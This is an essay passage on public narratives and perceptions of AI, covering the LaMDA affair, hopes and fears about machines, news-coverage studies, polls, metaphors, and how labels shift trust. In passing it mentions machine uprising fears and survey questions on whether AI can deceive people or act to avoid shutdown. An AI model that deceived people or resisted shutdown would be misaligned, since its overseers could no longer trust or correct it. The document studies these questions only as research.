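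Lemoine told the *Post* that if he hadn't known LaMDA was a program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight "that happens to know physics". In his farewell message he called it "a sweet kid" and asked his colleagues to look after it. Comparing the model to a child implies that it isn't yet the equal of an adult but will mature. Bory and colleagues conclude that Lemoine's story presents strong AI as "immature but imminent". *Imagining the Thinking Machine*, an earlier history of the myths around AI by Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore, describes the same rhetoric, in which present limitations will always soon be overcome.

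The habit has produced many bad forecasts, such as Simon's in 1965. Here the expectation of growth was largely right about ability, since language models have improved enormously since 2022, but it was no guide to sentience. A child's mind and abilities develop together, but there is no particular reason to think that a program gets closer to having feelings as it improves at physics.

The affair may have helped Google, despite the denials. Bory and colleagues observe that the affair advertised a model good enough to convince a software engineer that it was alive.

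### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- **Immortality and inhumanity.** AI might let us live much longer, but we might lose our identity on the way.
- **Ease and obsolescence.** AI might free us from work, but then nobody would need us.
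- **Gratification and alienation.** AI might meet our every desire, including for company, and leave us with no use for one another.
- **Dominance and uprising.** AI might give us power over others, but it might turn against us.

Cave and Dihal think control connects the hope and the fear in each pair. A machine that takes over a person's work gives them ease if they chose to stop working, but makes them obsolete if their employer made the choice.

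In a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal said another reason for the pairing is that our hopes require machines with humanlike qualities, which would give them the autonomy to refuse. This is persuasive for a robot butler that has to understand what its owner wants and act on its own judgement. But washing machines have freed people from a great deal of work without being able to refuse, and a program that searches for new drugs doesn't need that ability either.

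The pairs differ in how much intelligence they require. Narrow systems can bring ease and obsolescence on a small scale, because a translation program can save travellers trouble and put a translator out of work. Only something like AGI could make people unnecessary in nearly every job. Narrow AI can also bring dominance, since a weapon that is better at finding targets doesn't have to be good at anything else.

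Gratification and alienation require a system that can talk about whatever is on the user's mind, which rules out a chess program but not a chatbot. Someone could prefer the system's company even if it weren't sentient or as capable as a person in most fields. Narrow systems can help find medicines that lengthen lives, but nobody knows what immortality would require, or whether AGI would be enough. The fear of becoming more machine than human depends more on implants and prosthetics than on how general AI is.

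A machine uprising depends most clearly on broad ability. To turn against people and win, a machine would need goals that conflict with theirs and enough skill in enough fields to overcome their resistance. A narrow weapon could malfunction and disastrously fire on its own side, but that would not be an uprising.

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people in Britain about all eight ideas. Respondents rated each idea on two ten-point scales, one for concern versus excitement and one for likelihood. The table counts only answers in the three points at the relevant end of the scale.

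| Idea | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only immortality and ease excited more people than they worried. Cave and colleagues had intended the "perfect friend" as a hope, but it worried nearly three times as many people as it excited. The researchers take this as a sign that people recognised the fear that accompanies this hope.

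Respondents mostly rated the ideas that narrow AI could bring about as more likely, but the wording of the questions may explain much of this. The question about ease was only whether AI might make daily life easier, while the one about immortality was whether we could live forever. The question about uprising was whether AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us", with no mention of a revolt, so a person could agree while expecting the computers to stay obedient. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and the idea of a chatbot as a perfect friend may seem less far-fetched now.

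### What the news is about

Bory and colleagues say strong narratives have a clear advantage in media discussion of language models. They give examples rather than a count, but other researchers have counted such narratives.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, a period that includes the month of the LaMDA story. Ninety per cent focused on the present, and only five were exclusively about the future. The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used them tended to criticise them. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. A quarter of the articles mentioned bias or inequality, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's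 existence.

The experts interviewed for XR Stories' *Expert views about missing AI narratives* wanted more stories about the everyday realities of AI. These three newspapers were already printing many such stories and were far from obsessed with thinking machines. But in 41% of the articles, someone compared the present with the future, usually to say that AI would improve.

This was all before ChatGPT, which greatly increased the amount of coverage and might have changed its subject. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out the harms each article mentioned and sort them into categories. Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned any harm:

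- 50.6% mentioned societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception;
- 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy;
- 7.24% mentioned existential risks, including loss of control over AI.

The researchers had started with 42,853 articles, many of which mentioned no harm at all, so existential risk appeared in only about 3% of the whole collection. The figures are approximate. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand and found that GPT-4o had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. Paywalls kept many articles out of the sample.

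Even a small percentage of news coverage can amount to many articles. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) found 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI in European online media between January 2022 and July 2025. If 3% of those mentioned existential risk, that would be nearly 9,000 articles, enough for a regular news reader to come across the idea many times.

The categories also don't correspond exactly to the two pictures of AI. An article about lost jobs might describe a call centre that closed last month or predict that machines will do all work by 2040. In the six-country study mentioned earlier, 20% of the American articles fell into Allaham and colleagues' category "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That 20% included different subjects. Left-biased outlets wrote about topics such as how easily users could get round ChatGPT's safeguards, while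 right-biased outlets wrote about AI that might annihilate humankind.

Reporters can also write about a system in use as though it had a mind. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. It concludes that such language was present but not dominant, and that it varied more by outlet than by region.

More recent evidence points the same way but is more limited. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, find that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* most often discussed the technology's effects on society and the economy. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a report on 12,000 articles from 2025 by the media-analysis firm Carma, found ChatGPT in 36% of coverage and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 19%. Much of the news seems to be about products people can use, though an article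 that mentions ChatGPT may be mostly about superintelligence. These samples end before September 2026, when Brockman and Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and the proportions may well have changed since.

A more basic problem with counting subjects is that readers may combine what they learn from separate articles. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of the British press in which nearly 60% of articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. The same researchers thought the coverage encouraged readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies that together could solve almost any problem. This seems plausible, since someone who reads that AI can spot tumours, trade shares and write songs could easily imagine one machine that does all three, even if each report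 accurately describes a separate narrow program.

### The case for putting weak narratives first

Bory and colleagues conclude by calling for "normalising AI narratives", by which they mean moving weak narratives to the centre of public debate. They accept that general AI cannot be ruled out and that the debate should include it. But they think strong narratives get far more attention than the state of the technology justifies, and that discrimination, fake images and copyright disputes get too little as a result.

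This complaint looks wrong, or at least exaggerated, as a description of newspapers. But it also covers films, policy documents and public appeals, which the news studies didn't count. In an open letter in March 2023, for instance, the Future of Life Institute warned of "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace us and called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. One letter with famous signatories can influence a debate more than a hundred articles about customer service chatbots, so strong narratives could be rare in the news and still have a lot of influence.

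The plea also rests on the premise that all existing AI systems are narrow, which is no longer true. If every existing system were narrow, an accurate account of existing AI would always be a weak narrative, and any account of broad ability would describe a machine that doesn't exist. On that basis, Bory and colleagues say that their distinction helps "separate fiction from reality in AI".

GPT-6 Astra is an exception to this link because it is in use but isn't narrow. An accurate report on the range of work it can do needn't suggest that it is conscious or resembles a person. If we call that report a strong narrative, we group a true account of current software with the *Terminator* films, but if we call it weak, we have to drop the idea that weak narratives are about narrow AI.

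Much of the plea holds without the premise. If police arrest a woman because of a bad facial match, she has been harmed whether or not a more general system exists, and the public needs to know how the matching program works. Bory and colleagues are also right that commentators use a poor standard when they call ChatGPT a failure for falling short of human intelligence. That standard is also a poor one for Astra. Walsh looks for trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His search might settle whether Astra is AGI, but it wouldn't help an accountant decide whether to use it.

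They also warn that strong narratives are often convenient for the companies that spread them, which is true, but many weak narratives are convenient too. Among the articles that Vicsek and colleagues examined, 71% of those that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Most of this coverage was about products already in use, so a newspaper could stop writing about superintelligence and still publish many articles that promote companies' products.

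The plea would be stronger as a call for accounts of existing systems, narrow or broad, with evidence for the abilities they describe. The LaMDA story would not meet that standard, because a transcript is poor evidence of sentience. An article on Astra's range could meet it if the reporter had checked Astra's work and said how often it was wrong.

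## What people have in mind when they hear "AI"

In February 2026 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults for "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind" (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, while 7% thought of images and videos, 6% of generative AI or LLMs, and 3% of search engines.

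The remaining answers were scattered. Four per cent named the internet or technology in general, and another 4% gave a negative opinion of AI rather than naming a type. Virtual assistants, news and social media got 2% each. Medicine, customer service, scams and a few other subjects got 1% each, and agents and driverless cars each got less than 0.5%. Sixteen per cent gave answers that fitted none of Pew's categories, and 8% gave no answer.

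Chatbots were the most common picture of AI, but fewer than a third of people thought of them first. A chatbot falls somewhere between a credit-scoring algorithm and a superintelligence, and Pew's list has no category for either of those. The question's wording may have affected the answers, since asking for a "type" of AI encourages people to name a product.

People may associate AI with robots less than they did in 2023, but it is hard to be sure. In August of that year YouGov, a polling company, asked 1,000 US adults to choose what AI first brought to mind from a list of ten. Robotic automation systems got 20%, text-generation tools 13% and customer support chatbots 10%. People aged 45 and over were most likely to choose robotics, and younger adults text generation. When answering in their own words, the same people most often mentioned chatbots, robots and virtual assistants. The 20%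 isn't comparable with Pew's 8%, because a list can suggest answers that people wouldn't have thought of, and "robotic automation systems" might mean a welding arm in a car factory.

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner and mostly older. In the British survey that Cave and colleagues ran before ChatGPT, about a quarter of respondents described AI as robots. For a 2021 paper, Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and sorted their feelings about AI into four themes: exciting, useful, worrying and futuristic. The mix of feelings varied by country, so Pew's US results may not hold elsewhere.

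How people picture AI also seems to depend on the setting. *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025) reports two national US surveys, one on AI in the workplace and one on AI in everyday life. Workers defined AI mainly in terms of efficiency and automation, while the general public linked it to various everyday technologies. The two surveys had different respondents, so some of the difference may come from who answered. But it would make sense for the same person to think of AI as software that speeds up tasks at work and as a voice assistant at home.

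### What people say AI is like

Two people who both answer "chatbots" may have very different ideas of what a chatbot is. To learn more about what people picture, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected metaphors for AI in *From tools to thieves*. They recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, with about 1,000 people in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". The researchers told them that there were no wrong answers and that the aim was to learn how they were thinking.

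The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and they removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's. After these and other exclusions, about 11,790 metaphors remained. Software sorted most of them into 50 clusters by similarity of meaning, and the researchers merged these by hand into 20. For example, they put a chef combining ingredients and a person stringing ideas together in the same cluster. About 90% of the metaphors fell into the 20 clusters, twelve of which are shown in the table.

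| AI is like a... | Share | Example from a participant | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | "a very smart scientific calculator" | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | "an external brain" | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | "if google pretended to be a human" | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | "a good to average personal assistant" | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | "robot that tries to think" | Rose |
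| Computer | 7% | "a computer actively thinking" | Fell |
| Mirror | 4% | "a distorted mirror" | Fell |
| Child | 4% | "a child that needs to learn" | Rose |
| Synthesiser | 3% | "a painter" | Fell |
| Teacher | 3% | "a professor because it always has the answer" | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | "a friend you never had, but maybe never wanted" | Rose |
| God | 1% | "a God because It knows everything" | Rose |

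The other clusters include libraries, genies, animals and unexplored places such as the ocean. Only 57 people compared AI to a thief, mostly because of how it uses other people's writing and art.

Most of these metaphors don't clearly fit either a narrow or a general picture of AI. The researchers put calculators, which do one kind of job, in the same cluster as Swiss Army knives, which do several. The "brain" cluster comes closest to AGI, since many people in it thought of AI as capable of human-level reasoning, but someone who calls AI an external brain may only mean that it helps with homework.

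The robot cluster grew during the months when chatbots were spreading fastest. It should have shrunk if experience with real products were simply replacing the pictures from films. The data can't show why it grew, because different people took part each month. The samples matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and education, but Prolific's users do paid tasks online, so they may know more about chatbots than most Americans.

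### Measuring anthropomorphism with pronouns

Cheng and colleagues also wanted to know how humanlike AI was in these metaphors. People may treat a computer as a social being without realising it, so asking them directly may not work. The researchers adapted an existing measure called AnthroScore, which relies on pronouns. For the metaphor "AI is a teacher", it works like this:

1. Remove "AI" from the sentence, leaving "___ is a teacher".
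2. Give the sentence to a language model that predicts missing words, and note the probabilities of "he", "she" and "it".
3. Add the probabilities of "he" and "she", divide the total by the probability of "it", and take the logarithm.
4. Count the metaphor as anthropomorphic if the result is above zero, which happens whenever "he" and "she" together are more likely than "it".

If the model gives "he" 40%, "she" 20% and "it" 3%, the ratio is 60 to 3, or 20. Its natural logarithm is about 3, so the metaphor counts as anthropomorphic. For "AI is a calculator", the model might give "he" and "she" 1% each and "it" 60%. The ratio is one thirtieth and its logarithm about −3.4, so this metaphor doesn't count. If a participant wrote only a phrase such as "a wise teacher", the researchers first added "AI is" to the beginning.

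By this measure, anthropomorphism rose by 34% over the period. This is presumably a relative increase, so a share of 20% would have grown to about 27%. The rise fits the table, where teachers and friends gained while computers and search engines lost.

The score is only a rough guide to what people believe because it depends heavily on the noun they choose. Someone who calls AI a teacher may mean only that it explains things, but the metaphor still counts as humanlike. Someone who calls AI a computer that is actively thinking is saying it has a mental life, but the metaphor probably doesn't count, because "it" is the natural pronoun for a computer. The 34% is good evidence that people were choosing more humanlike comparisons, but weaker evidence that more of them thought AI had a mind.

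In September 2025, Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* found that 37% of Americans thought their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions, 47% thought it didn't, and 16% weren't sure. Only 353 people answered, so each figure could be off by several percentage points.

Cheng and colleagues also scored the metaphors for warmth and competence by comparing their wording with lists of words that suggest each quality or its opposite. Warmth rose by 41%, but competence fell by 8%. One participant, for example, compared AI to an uncle who is right half the time. Competence may have fallen because more people had used a chatbot by 2024 and seen it make mistakes. Metaphors that suggested more warmth or more competence were associated with greater trust in AI.

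### What people think happens inside a chatbot

A person's metaphor for AI doesn't show how they think it works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults multiple-choice questions about this. Mishra (2026) analysed the answers in *How do people think AI works?* Eighty-six per cent knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but far fewer knew how chatbots do it.

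When asked how AI learns to write, 39% chose the best answer, that it read huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written rules for writing, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Those who chose rules have in mind something like a hand-written credit-scoring program.

The survey also asked what a chatbot is doing when it replies:

- 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database;
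- 28% said it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned;
- 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses;
- 6% said a person in the background writes each answer.

Mishra counts only the second answer as correct. With four options, people choosing at random would get it right 25% of the time, so 28% is barely better than chance. Using chatbots doesn't seem to help. Among regular users, 27% chose the correct answer and 44% chose the database.

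The database answer is understandable, because many chatbots can now search the web before they reply, and users may see links under an answer. But the chatbot still composes the answer itself and can get it wrong even when the source is right. "Guessing the next word" is also an incomplete description, because it leaves out the training that rewards a model for results.

Mishra worries that people who picture a chatbot as a database will trust it too much, and this seems right. They expect a wrong answer only where someone has entered a wrong fact. Only 51% of respondents knew that a chatbot makes something up when it "hallucinates". Another 21% thought it was creating images in its mind, and 18% thought too many questions had overwhelmed it. People who didn't use chatbots did slightly better than those who did (52% to 49%).

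Picturing AI as a database can also make people expect too little of it. Today's models can write working programs for problems that nobody has solved before, which a database can't do. Someone with this picture might therefore trust a court case that a chatbot invented, and also assume that no such system could ever do an accountant's job.

People also differ in what they think AI can do. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, tested Americans' knowledge of AI's abilities and put three in five in a middle level of knowledge. Just under half correctly judged whether AI can deceive people, and fewer correctly judged whether it can act to avoid being shut down.

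### Whether people expect machines to surpass them

Pollsters rarely ask about AGI by name, and many people wouldn't know the term. In *My hobby*, the blogger nablatheta describes asking 38 people, apparently from in or around the AI field, what AGI stands for. Only 63% knew, and one wrong guess was "Amazon general intelligence". The survey was informal, but the general public is unlikely to do better.

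Most polls use other words to describe the machine. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 US adults in February and March 2026 how likely it was that some technology would one day be "more intelligent than people". Nineteen per cent said it had already happened, 24% called it very likely, 22% called it somewhat likely, 23% thought it unlikely, and 12% weren't sure. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that people who had worked in the technology industry gave similar answers, with 20% saying it had already happened and 54% calling it likely.

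The question doesn't define "more intelligent", so the 19% might include both someone who thinks AGI has arrived and someone thinking of a pocket calculator.

An October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo shows how much people's answers depend on the statement they are asked to rate. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 64% thought it likely that AI would "be able to perform any intellectual task a human can", which is close to a definition of AGI. Yet 61% also thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". If the same people rated both statements, at least 25% called both likely.

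Those two views are compatible, because a machine could match people without surpassing them. But 63% also thought AI was likely to become so intellectually advanced that humans lose control of it, which is harder to reconcile with AI never surpassing them. At least 24% must have accepted both claims. They may have taken "somewhat likely" to mean "it could happen", in which case the answers are poor evidence of what anyone expects.

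Answers also depend on which humans AI is compared with. In YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), a poll that ended on 1 June 2026, 21% of adults under 45 and 14% of older adults said AI was better than humans at reasoning and thinking. When YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* compared AI with the average person in July, 33% said AI could think better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. The change of comparison seems a likelier explanation for the difference than a shift in opinion over six weeks, since "humans" may bring to mind the cleverest people.

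The July poll also shows that many people don't think of intelligence as one quantity. On factual questions, 44% of respondents thought AI was better than people and 18% thought it was worse. The split was 33% to 28% for complex reasoning and 25% to 37% for creativity. Respondents preferred AI to the average elementary school pupil by 40 points. Toby Walsh, who compared Astra with an eight-year-old, would presumably say they were thinking of school subjects.

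Recent polls provide less evidence of when people expect such machines. *High-level machine intelligence*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports a 2018 survey that asked Americans when machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. The median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028 and 70% by 2038, well above experts' estimates at the time. So the expectation predates ChatGPT. But most respondents had probably never considered the question, and people who have no idea of a probability often pick one near the middle of the scale.

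In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers and the public whether AI will have experiences of its own. The median estimate among the 838 members of the public was a 30% chance by 2034 and 60% by 2100, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). These forecasts are about something like Searle's question rather than how much machines will be able to do.

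Changes over time are hard to follow because pollsters keep changing the question. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) found that long-running, comparable data on opinions about AI is rare. One exception is a YouGov series that began in 2021. Our World in Data's *Robot intelligence survey* (2026) shows that its wording includes statements such as "Robots will never be able to develop higher levels of intelligence than humans". Someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot may find this question odd, and could reasonably expect a lot from software and very little from robots. All these polls came before the AGI announcements of September 2026.

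### The systems that don't come to mind

Ranking, scoring and filtering systems hardly appear in these answers. Pew's list has no category for spam filters, fraud checks on bank cards or programs that choose the next video. Some may be among the other answers (16%), and a few people who said "social media" may have meant the ranking of posts.

People recognise more kinds of AI than they name. In a second poll in August 2023, YouGov described ten technologies that could all count as AI and asked which were examples of it. Seventy-six per cent counted a customer-service chatbot as AI, 69% a self-driving car and 63% a tool that helps doctors read medical images. Only 46% counted a fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep.

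People notice a chatbot because it replies to them, but applicants don't see a credit-scoring program at work. This may explain some of the answers when Pew asked how often people interact with AI. Thirty-six per cent said at least several times a day, but 34% said less often than several times a week. Many of that 34% must have email accounts with spam filters that check their messages every day. They may not know that a spam filter is AI, or they may reasonably feel that they don't "interact" with it.

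Online search is a useful case because there are records of what people saw. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2025) examined a month of browsing and found that about six in ten respondents had visited a search page with an AI-generated summary. People seem to notice these summaries. In a separate survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* found that 65% came across them at least sometimes, though 13% weren't sure how often. Search engines usually label the summary as AI, but they also use machine learning to rank the links below it without labeling it, so a person can notice the AI summary without realizing that AI also ranked the links.

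Household devices are similar. Before asking about video doorbells, Pew explained that some use AI to recognise a person or a package. After this explanation, 18% of all adults said they had one. Pew's list of first associations with AI has no category for doorbells, or for the vacuum cleaners and thermostats Pew asked about in the same way.

Researchers sometimes leave out the same systems. Cheng and colleagues measured people's use of AI by asking about eight tools, including ChatGPT, Midjourney and Claude, and participants could add others. They acknowledge that this missed less obvious uses, such as AI in search and text completion. A person whose bank, employer and email provider all run algorithms on their data could therefore count as a non-user.

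This makes it hard to apply general opinions about AI to particular systems. In Pew's survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. Most of these respondents probably weren't thinking of credit scores. A pollster would have to ask about credit scoring by name to find out whether they want stricter rules for it or think the present ones are fine.

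## How the word used changes the judgement

A pollster who asks specifically about credit scoring still has to choose a name for the program that does it, and "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence" could all be accurate. If the word changes how people judge the program, the poll partly measures their reaction to its wording.

### One system under several names

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments on whether the word used for a system changes how people judge it. In the first, 397 people, most of them British, each read one of ten terms that researchers use for systems that make or support decisions, such as "computer", "robot", "machine learning" and "sophisticated statistical model". They learned nothing else about the system and rated its properties from 1 to 5.

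The term had its largest effects on how familiar the system seemed and on whether people had a clear picture of it, explaining 44% and 36% of the variation in those ratings. Its effects on other properties were smaller. "Artificial intelligence" averaged 4.01 for competence, compared with 3.74 for "algorithm" and 3.44 for "sophisticated statistical model". It also got the highest rating for humanlike qualities such as intentions and desires, ahead of "robot", but that rating was only 2.39, so on average people disagreed that AI had such qualities.

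The same people then rated how well the system would do thirteen tasks compared with a human. The term made no detectable difference to these ratings, but the task made a large difference. People rated the system 1.8 points higher at predicting the weather than at diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that when people compare a system with a human, they treat every term as simply "not a human". If so, polls on whether AI will surpass people may be less sensitive to the label than other polls.

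In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version, Chris works in a factory, and a system uses records of past breakdowns to decide which part of the machinery he should check. In the other, he works in a call centre, and a system judges his performance from the content and tone of his calls. The story referred to the decision-maker as "a manager" or by one of six names for a machine. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the decision was to Chris and how much they trusted the decision-maker to do the job well.

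| Decision-maker | Fairness, call centre | Fairness, factory | Trust, call centre | Trust, factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 5.96 | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 5.56 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 5.73 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 5.89 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 5.67 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 5.91 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
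| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 5.62 | 2.48 | 4.94 |

In the call centre, "artificial intelligence" was rated lowest for fairness and trust. "Sophisticated statistical model" was rated highest among the machines, about one point above "artificial intelligence" on fairness and 1.2 points above it on trust. In the factory the gaps were much smaller and "sophisticated statistical model" was rated lowest on both, so no single label makes a system look better in every setting.

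The task affected ratings more than the term did. Averaged over the six machine names, fairness ratings were 2.3 points higher and trust ratings 2.0 points higher in the factory than in the call centre. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people already expect machines to hand out maintenance jobs, so they pay little attention to the name. A machine that judges an employee is more surprising, so people may look for clues about it, and the name is one of the few they have.

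Each group had only 40 to 48 people, so the one-point difference in fairness could plausibly be anything from about 0.4 to 1.7. It is also the largest of many differences, and the largest is often partly due to chance. The word "sophisticated" is a compliment, so "sophisticated artificial intelligence" might also have done better than plain "artificial intelligence". On a third measure, made up of seven questions about whether the procedure was just, the term had no clear effect.

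The experiment partly repeated an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, who found that people trusted an algorithm to assign work about as much as they trusted a manager. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot". With the other four terms, including Lee's own word "algorithm", trust was significantly lower than for the manager. They conclude that the choice of term can determine whether one study appears to confirm another. The warning is fair, but the six trust ratings were all between 4.60 and 5.28. In groups this small, a modest difference can easily fall on either side of the threshold for significance.

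People can reasonably let a label influence them when they know nothing else about a system, because its name is evidence of what it does. Langer and colleagues expect the effect to shrink when people also learn how accurate the system is, but they didn't test this.

### Whether people take the advice

Someone may rate a system badly in a questionnaire and still follow its advice. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies that measured behaviour as well as opinion. In the first, 115 people said whether they would prefer advice from a human or from an AI system, which was given various names. The two tasks were predicting stock prices and measuring romantic attraction.

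In the second, the researchers randomly gave each of 568 people one of the names and one of the tasks, and measured how far each person's guess moved towards the advice. Someone who guesses that a share will cost $100, is told it will cost $120 and changes their guess to $105 has moved a quarter of the way, a "weight of advice" of 0.25.

People preferred "algorithm" to "chatbot" and were more likely to follow advice labelled "algorithm". This makes sense for stock prices, because "algorithm" suggests a program built for calculation and "chatbot" suggests one built for conversation. But Chacon and colleagues found the same preference when the advice was about romantic attraction, where calculation has no obvious advantage. Perhaps people had seen chatbots make mistakes but couldn't recall mistakes by anything they called an algorithm.

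Americans now think of chatbots more than anything else when they hear "AI", so a bank that calls its credit-scoring program "AI" may lead customers to judge it partly by their experience of ChatGPT.

Wording can also affect people's anxiety. In an experiment with 552 people, *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* found that participants viewed "computers" more positively than "robots" or "new technologies".

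### "AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence"

None of these experiments used the words at the centre of the dispute over narrow and general AI. Searches found no experiment that randomly gave people "AI", "AGI" or "superintelligence" as the name of the same system, though one may exist. The gap matters in practice now that US federal agencies have to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

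The nearest evidence comes from a 2023 US survey, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), that asked people to guess how many years away various kinds of AI were. Excluding those who answered "never", the median guess was two years for AGI and five years for human-level AI, superintelligence and sentient AI. These answers are odd, because AGI and human-level AI are roughly the same thing, and superintelligence should take longer than either. Many respondents probably didn't draw these distinctions, and "general" may sound less demanding than "human-level".

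Changing the description doesn't always change the forecast. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gave two definitions of a machine with roughly human abilities to different samples of Americans in 2017 and 2018, and both groups forecast similar dates. We can't tell from either survey whether people would trust a credit-scoring program less if a government department called it superintelligence.

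### One word, different thoughts

Even when a poll uses the same word for everyone, people may answer with different things in mind. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* uses this to explain an apparent conflict between two polls. Ipsos (2025) found that 42% of Americans agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", while 41% disagreed. Pew Research Center (2025) found Americans much more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, by 50% to 10% according to Second Raven.

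On 30 October 2025, Second Raven asked 500 US adults the Ipsos question. Fifty per cent agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had in mind when they answered. Most had pictured tools like ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had thought of AI in an abstract or futuristic sense.

The post doesn't report how opinions differed between these pictures. Its main finding is that opinions varied with the effects people considered. Of those who thought only about effects on individuals, such as saving time, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Of the other 36% of the sample, who had also considered effects on society, including lost jobs, surveillance and the power of large companies, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

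The difference is too large to be chance, but it is only a correlation. The post says the outcomes were "determined entirely by what the respondent was thinking about", which can't be right, because nearly a third of those who considered society still agreed. The interviewer asked for reasons after people had answered, so someone who already disliked AI might have mentioned job losses because they make a better argument than dislike. Or a third factor, such as working in a threatened trade, might make people both think about society and oppose AI. A pollster could test whether the thoughts change the answer by asking a random half of the sample to consider society first and the other half to consider their own lives.

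Second Raven also has an interest in its conclusion that standard surveys mislead policymakers, since its post ends by recommending AI-assisted interviews like its own. It calls the overall result "familiar", but the share who disagreed was about half what Ipsos had found.

A simpler explanation for much of the conflict between the two polls is that a person can find a product useful and still be nervous about it. Ipsos also asked its respondents about their feelings, and 64% of the Americans said AI products made them nervous, while 38% said they made them excited. The same Americans were evenly split on benefits. In addition, Pew's question was about increased use, which prompts people to think about where AI is heading.

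Still, other evidence suggests that people judge AI's effects on themselves and on society differently. Across the 30 countries in the Ipsos survey, 38% expected AI to improve their own job and 16% expected it to make it worse. For their country's job market, 31% expected AI to make things better and 35% expected it to make them worse. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 25% of Americans surveyed said AI's benefits "for society" outweighed the drawbacks, and 36% said the reverse. YouGov's figures aren't directly comparable with those from Ipsos, because 39% of YouGov's respondents chose "about equal" or "don't know".

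### How well metaphors predict trust

People's pictures of AI might predict how much they trust it. Cheng and colleagues asked the people who gave them metaphors how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to adopt it, for example by relying on its decisions or sharing their feelings with it. Their full statistical model explained 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to adopt.

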